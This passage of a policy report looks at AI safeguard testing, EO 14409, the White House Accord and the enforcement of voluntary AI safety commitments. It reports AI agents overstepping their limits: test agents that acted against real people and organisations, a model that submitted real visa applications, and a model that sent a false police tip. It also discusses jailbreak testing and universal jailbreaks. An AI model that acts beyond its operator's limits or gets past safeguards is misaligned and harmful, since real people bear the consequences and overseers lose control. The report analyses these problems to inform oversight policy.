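Testing a safeguard is a search for something that may not exist. One bypass proves that the safeguard has a weakness. If the testers find none, the safeguard may be strong, or they may have tried the wrong things, and there is no similar curve to tell them which. Suppose every attempt has the same small chance q of getting through. After n failures, the largest q that the testers cannot reject at the usual 95% level is given by

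(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 failed attempts, q could still be 0.3%. If users then made 100,000 attempts, about 300 would succeed.

In practice, attackers do better than tests suggest, because they invent techniques the testers never tried and can copy any that work. UK AISI announced in February 2026 that it had developed an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer could have tested its safeguards in good faith in January, found no weaknesses, and still have been vulnerable to this technique.

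UK AISI found vulnerabilities in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its trends report. Officials can therefore assume that a new model has some weakness, and they learn little from a report that only confirms this. They would learn more if they knew how many hours a skilled person needs to find a bypass, how much it lets a user do, and how quickly the developer can fix the weakness.

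Amazon's quick success with Fable 5 is therefore compatible with the results of the long search before the model's release. That search was good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but it did not measure how many narrow ones there were.

A good result may also hold only while nobody changes the model. In October 2026, UK AISI assessed removing dangerous material from training data as a safeguard for open-weight models that work with proteins. It found that the method was effective, but that it may not remain so after a user trains the model further, which the developer can't prevent.

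### What two days or a month can establish

An evaluation is quick only if most of the work is already done. UK AISI spent two years building the software and other systems it uses to test frontier models. The timings below are rough estimates that assume a government has similar systems, a trained team and access to the model.

| Time | Question | What limits the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | Does the reported bypass work, and how often? | Little, if the source supplies its prompts |
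| Two days | Can other available models do the same tasks? | It covers only the tasks in the report |
| Two days | Can the model complete an existing simulated attack? | A success is informative; a failure may mean too little effort |
| A month | How often does it succeed, and how much does a larger budget help? | Dozens of long attempts, whose records staff must read |
| A month | How hard is it to find a new bypass, or a variation that defeats the repair? | The skill and number of the people searching |
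| Not at all | Is the model free of bypasses? | Nobody can try every possible prompt |
| Not at all | How much damage will attackers do with it? | It depends on who uses the model and how well their targets are defended |

Under EO 14409, the government gets about a month with a covered frontier model. That is probably long enough to measure hacking ability well, because computers can run many attempts at once. They can't speed up biology in the same way. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that UK AISI found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus as with the internet alone. The institute tested this in a real laboratory, where people have to learn techniques and wait for results. If Amazon's warning had been about viruses, a new study of that kind would probably have taken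 longer than the 18-day shutdown.

Planning can save some testing time. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's evaluation institute advises teams with limited resources to first ask what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. The institute says they should then run light tests to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. Following this advice on 12 June would have meant asking which finding would make officials accept a repair instead of a withdrawal. If none would have, there was no point in rushing the tests.

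Rushing a test can also be dangerous. UK AISI runs its hacking tests with some safety filters disabled and gives the models access to the open internet. According to its *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026, and found that agents in a routine test had acted against real people and organisations. One of the models involved was Mythos 5. This happened even though UK AISI had far more experience than most governments, so a new team trying to produce an answer in two days would need to be especially careful.

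### Caution or restraint

Several of these errors make models look weaker than they are, which is a reason for caution. Testers limit the effort put into each test, use simple software around the model, and may run out of hard tasks. Their results also go out of date quickly. Mythos Preview, for example, got further on both networks after an update that was not a new release. An official who hears that a model failed a test should treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability on the day of the test. If she waits for certainty, the model may be in public use for months before anyone measures its full ability.

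Tests can also overstate a model's danger, which is an argument for restraint. Undefended test networks make an attack look easier than it would be in practice, and undetected cheating makes a model look more skilled than it is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, notes a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet was released without leading to a catastrophe. That is some evidence that test scores exaggerate the danger, but a few months without a catastrophe cannot rule out a rare one, and victims of an attack may not know that the attacker used AI.

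The benefits of restricting a model may also be short-lived. UK AISI found in July that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Withdrawing a model might therefore keep its abilities from attackers for only about half a year. Defenders could use that time to repair their systems, but without the model's help.

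If officials restricted every model whose safety was uncertain, they would have to restrict all frontier models, because none has passed a test that proves it safe. But if they always waited for certainty, they could never act on a warning until attackers had confirmed it. The act-first calculation avoids both extremes by weighing the probability of danger against the drawbacks of restriction, though it relies on the assumption that testing will eventually end.

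Some questions can be tested in a limited time. If officials restrict a model for two days while they repeat a reported bypass and try it on rival models, they will have useful evidence afterward, even if it does not settle everything. Such a restriction is easier to defend than one that lasts until someone proves that no bypass exists, which is reportedly what officials were waiting for after the June directive. They could instead set a standard in advance, such as 500 hours of expert searching without finding a universal jailbreak. Engineers could roughly estimate how much risk would remain after 500 hours or 5,000, but officials would have to decide how much of it to accept.

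## Whether orders without penalties can change what companies do

A safety standard such as 500 hours of expert searching for a universal jailbreak matters only if developers follow it. They would have to pay for the search and postpone the release if the experts found one. EO 14409, the June 2026 order on the cyber capabilities of AI models, has no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part, and neither does the White House Accord that six companies signed in September. Companies may cooperate anyway, because they benefit or because they fear what the government could do to them under other laws.

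### What an executive order can do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies he runs. He can tell the NSA to build a test or the Commerce Department to write a rule, and officials who ignore him may lose their jobs. Companies don't work for him, so an order binds them only if it relies on a statute that gives the executive power over them, on a contract they have signed, or on the government's choice of what to buy. When President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952 without authority from Congress, the Supreme Court stopped him.

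The administration used its buying power against Anthropic by telling federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had risked that business rather than accept the Pentagon's terms, so this pressure has limits when a company has many private customers.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found. The order gave the department no power to block a release.

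This was a legal duty, but the Act's maximum penalty for wilfully refusing such a demand is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a large developer. The stronger reasons to comply were probably that reporting tests the company had already run took little effort, and that executives were reluctant to break a federal law.

BIS proposed a rule in 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when President Trump took office. He revoked the order on his first day, as Mondaq notes, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

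EO 14409 only partly restores the 2023 policy, though PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* presents it as a return to that policy. The 2023 order required developers to give the government their own test results, while EO 14409 invites them to let the government do the testing. The government could learn more under the newer order, but only from developers that agree to take part.

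### How EO 14409 works

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). They must build and update a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST, the parent body of the testing office CAISI, has only a consulting role.

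The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase follows a sentence about setting the threshold, so it could refer only to that. The Federation of American Scientists paper interprets it as also including the decision on each model.

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to selected power companies on 31 March and to the public in May. It can first ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access from about 1 March, because the access period of up to 30 days comes before the release to the power companies, not the public release. The developer and the government can also jointly choose those early customers, called trusted partners.

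The government has published no criteria for trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists paper proposes that NIST write some, based on what an organisation does. A hospital network could then check whether it qualified, and a developer would know in advance which customers officials were likely to accept. The dispute over who had access to Mythos shows the trouble that a lack of criteria can cause.

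Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order rules out using this part of it to create a licence or permit for new models. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but those penalties don't apply to developers that decline to share a model.

Companies also cannot enforce the order's promise to protect their secrets, because it creates no right that anyone could assert against the government in court. A developer whose model leaked from a government laboratory would have to find another law to sue under.

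### Whether officials met the deadlines

The order set two main deadlines. Five tasks were due within 30 days, by 2 July, and mostly concerned the government's own defences, including a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate fixes for software flaws. The classified tests and the voluntary framework were due within 60 days, by 1 August.

A White House official said the administration finished the framework on schedule, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it, so outsiders cannot check the official's claim.

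Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the tests but not the framework, so observers had expected to see the framework. An official replied that the government did not have to broadcast everything that was unclassified.

It is also unclear how much the companies knew. Semafor's sources said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House meeting on 4 August. But Fortune (2026) relayed a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and sent back edits. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final version.

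If the largest developers did edit the draft, they helped write rules that their smaller competitors could not read. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. They would have to decide whether to join without knowing the rules. By contrast, Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act has public criteria for classifying risks, so a European start-up can look up the rules.

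### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. Hindustan Times reported that the companies promised to work with auditors who would assess whether their systems behaved as intended, and to keep their tools from hacking into other systems. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", a term with no legal meaning.

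On 3 December, the companies and the administration agreed on the Accord's first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* is the source for the dates below, and Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) is the source for most of the gaps.

| Due | What each company should do | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | When the auditor must finish an audit |
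| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | When the controls must be fully in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

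Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to the nonbinding agreement. The deadlines help because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But a company could meet all four deadlines before any model is audited. Each company also hires its own auditor, and factory auditors in Gujarat reported false readings under the same arrangement.

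Existing law may give the Accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned could face a case. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the Accord. The FTC would find it much harder to act against a company that made only vague promises or quietly missed a deadline than against one that made false statements.

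The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, starting a 120-day period that runs until about 12 February 2027. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force asked the president's science and technology council for a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. The meeting put chairman Jay Clayton and national cyber director Sean Cairncross in charge of following up on the Accord. Cairncross lost his job five weeks later.

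Clayton has argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. These laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed. They could make a developer pay for an attack on a hospital if lawyers could trace the attack to its model, but they would not give officials a month to test the model beforehand.

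### Mandatory incident reporting

The group's firmest demand so far is about incidents. In early October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. The department processed none of them. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one.

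The Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose such incidents and repair the damage, in a statement first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step but specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

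A week later, MeriTalk reported that the group was still considering mandatory reporting. Clayton said that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", and that officials were still developing the reporting process. Without a statute or contract behind it, the October announcement was only a request.

Federal agencies have made more progress on defining what developers should report. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to Hoefer, the practices define a control incident as one in which an AI agent, uninstructed, takes significant action that breaks its operator's limits. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. Jailbreaks do not count as control incidents because a person causes them, but officials also want them reported through the group's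 wider reporting system.

### When a company complies

The company's choice comes down to a comparison of costs. Complying costs it c and gains it goodwill worth g, but it may still suffer a sanction that costs F, with probability qC. If it refuses, it saves c but faces the sanction with probability qN. It complies when

c − g + qC × F ≤ qN × F

or, rearranged,

c ≤ g + (qN − qC) × F

The size of the sanction therefore matters less than how much complying lowers the chance of suffering it. Suppose complying costs $50 million, brings no goodwill, and the sanction would cost $1 billion:

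| Chance of sanction if it refuses | Chance if it complies | Incentive to comply | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | $90 million | Yes |
| 10% | 8% | $20 million | No |
| 10% | 10% | Nothing | No |

In the middle row, the government could get compliance by raising the sanction to $2.5 billion. But a company that complied would then expect to lose $200 million to mistaken sanctions, on top of the $50 million it spent on complying. In the last row, no sanction is large enough to get compliance, because the government can't tell which companies comply and a company therefore gains nothing by obeying.

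This is where technical capacity comes in. Suppose officials check half of all developers and sanction any that fail. If their test catches 80% of violators and wrongly fails 10% of compliant developers, complying lowers the risk by

0.5 × (80% − 10%) = 35 percentage points

If an inexperienced team fails 50% of violators and 45% of compliant companies, complying lowers the risk of a sanction by only 2.5 points. With a $1 billion sanction, the skilled team creates a $350 million incentive to comply. The inexperienced team creates a $25 million incentive, less than the company's $50 million cost of complying. Better testers can increase compliance more than a heavier fine.

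Under a purely voluntary scheme F is zero, so companies take only the steps that earn enough goodwill to justify their cost. They are likely to take cheap steps that others will notice and neglect expensive ones that nobody sees. The condition leaves out a company's own fear of an accident and its staff's ethics. Those motives may matter a great deal at AI developers, but a government can't count on them at every company.

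### Whether the June directive helped the voluntary process

Until the June directive, issued ten days after EO 14409, a developer could expect few consequences for ignoring the order. The directive showed that the Commerce Department could use a different law to take a model offline in an evening, which made F in the condition above very large. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already called the framework voluntary "with mandatory implications". Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although no law required it to.

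The directive also gave developers a reason to doubt that cooperation would do much to protect them from sanctions, if the government had approved Fable 5's release, as Anthropic says. But if Anthropic had declined a request for a delay, as an official said, the directive punished a refusal and gave other developers a reason to agree to such requests.

Other developers had no way to tell which account was true. Fortune reported that five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach" and cited the directive as an example. A company that thinks sanctions are unpredictable (the middle row of the table) may spend money on good relations with the White House instead of better safeguards, because those relations seem more likely to determine what happens to it.

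No developer is known to have withdrawn from the process in protest. The largest companies came to the August meeting, and six of them signed the Accord. But attending a meeting takes little effort, and staying away might have annoyed officials who had just shown their power. OpenAI's staged release is better evidence of the directive's effect because a delay costs money, though OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing anyway. The directive probably made companies more eager to be seen cooperating, but it is much less certain that it made them take expensive precautions.

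The threat of a sanction could even discourage developers from reporting incidents. Suppose a developer finds that its model has broken into another company's system, and nobody else has noticed. If the developer says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the incident comes out and it suffers the $1 billion sanction. If it reports the incident, there is a 15% chance that officials impose the sanction. Staying quiet therefore reduces the developer's expected loss by $50 million, and doubling the sanction would double that amount.

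Hoefer also points out that a candid report describes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. He cites research by the think tank GovAI that recommends encouraging early and candid reports. One way would be to promise lighter treatment for companies that report promptly.

So far, the companies that disclose incidents have drawn most of the criticism. Anthropic revealed that a model had sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July, and that the company had discovered this in late September. The police fairly criticised the delay, but a company that had looked less carefully might never have found the tip to disclose.

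### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including commitments to test models before release and protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed scoring guide based on the commitments.

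OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Those scores fit the prediction about goodwill, since security against theft is expensive and the public rarely sees it. But the researchers could grade only what companies had disclosed. A company that kept its excellent security secret, perhaps for good reason, would score zero. The scores also don't measure what the commitments achieved, because some companies would have tested their models without promising to.

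*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by the economists Andrew King and Michael Lenox, examined Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that the American chemical industry started after the Bhopal disaster. Member companies improved their pollution records more slowly than other chemical companies did. King and Lenox argued that a programme that could not punish its members attracted companies that wanted its reputation without doing the work.

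Chemical plants had well-established measures of pollution, which made laggards fairly easy to identify. AI developers have no equally settled measure of a model's danger, so it would be easier for them to join a scheme and change little. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and officials and journalists watch them far more closely than anyone watched most chemical plants.

### Fines in the European Union

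The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer solely for answering a demand for information with incorrect or misleading material.

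For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If complying reduced its chance of that fine from 10% to 8%, the expected fine would fall by $30 million, still less than the $50 million cost in the example. The Commission, like American officials, therefore needs people who can tell a good safety assessment from a poor one.

The European Commission says its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. They included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office also promotes AI research and adoption, so only some of the staff could work on testing frontier models. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts for an evaluation, which would help if enough experts are available.

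The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how well fines work. The Commission had already obtained access to Mythos through a deal with Anthropic, which PPC Land reports it confirmed on 1 June. Anthropic may have been more willing to agree because it knew the Commission would soon be able to demand information.

The EU's code of practice similarly combines choice and compulsion. It describes ways for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act, and signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to it. A company that stays out of the White House Accord has no such duties.

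### The defence of voluntary orders

The clearest advantage of orders without penalties is speed. The administration had 60 days to produce its framework and says it met that deadline. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce it against general-purpose models until more than five years later. When a new model can find software flaws better than almost any person, a weak arrangement in place in August may do more good than a strong one that takes several more years.

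Voluntary arrangements are also easier to change. The 2023 order's threshold was based on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is simple to measure but a poor guide to whether the model can hack. Under EO 14409, the NSA can replace its tests as models improve, without a new law. But a president can revoke an order just as easily, as happened to the 2023 order, which gives companies a reason not to build expensive procedures around one.

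Cooperation gives the government access and help that would be hard to compel. CAISI's voluntary agreements brought it models with reduced safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, as saying that such collaborations helped it "scale our work in the public interest". If the law compelled developers to take part, they might send only what it listed. A developer that wanted the tests to succeed could also lend its engineers to explain a strange result.

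This argument is weaker when the company expects a bad result. Developers have good reason to offer access when they think their model will pass, but they can delay or decline when they fear it will fail. A voluntary scheme could therefore produce many useful tests of fairly safe models and miss the model that officials most needed to test.

Voluntary orders can also lead to law. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the framework could lead to more substantial federal oversight. Officials would learn which tests are useful and how long they take, and Congress could then require the useful ones.

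But some officials see voluntary measures as a substitute for law. Emil Michael, a vice chairman of the Super Intelligence Force, warned in November that without a framework that the public trusted, "535 legislators" might write rules that could kill the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He promised to publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers.

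The midterm elections made legislation more likely by giving Democrats majorities in both houses. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, the bill that would license outside assessors, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. The new version would expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A statutory duty to report would settle whether the October demand is binding, though the president could still veto the bill.

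Anthropic has privately circulated its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft, which would require developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department. To halt a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The June directive involved no judge, and Amazon's report alone would probably not have met that standard. The draft would give the government stronger powers to demand information but weaker powers to act on it, which would suit Anthropic because it has already had two models taken offline.

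Even with a law, the government would still need skilled testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined an OpenAI proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but developers could release a model if CAISI missed a deadline. An understaffed CAISI would miss many deadlines, so the mandatory test would delay releases without showing officials whether the models were dangerous.
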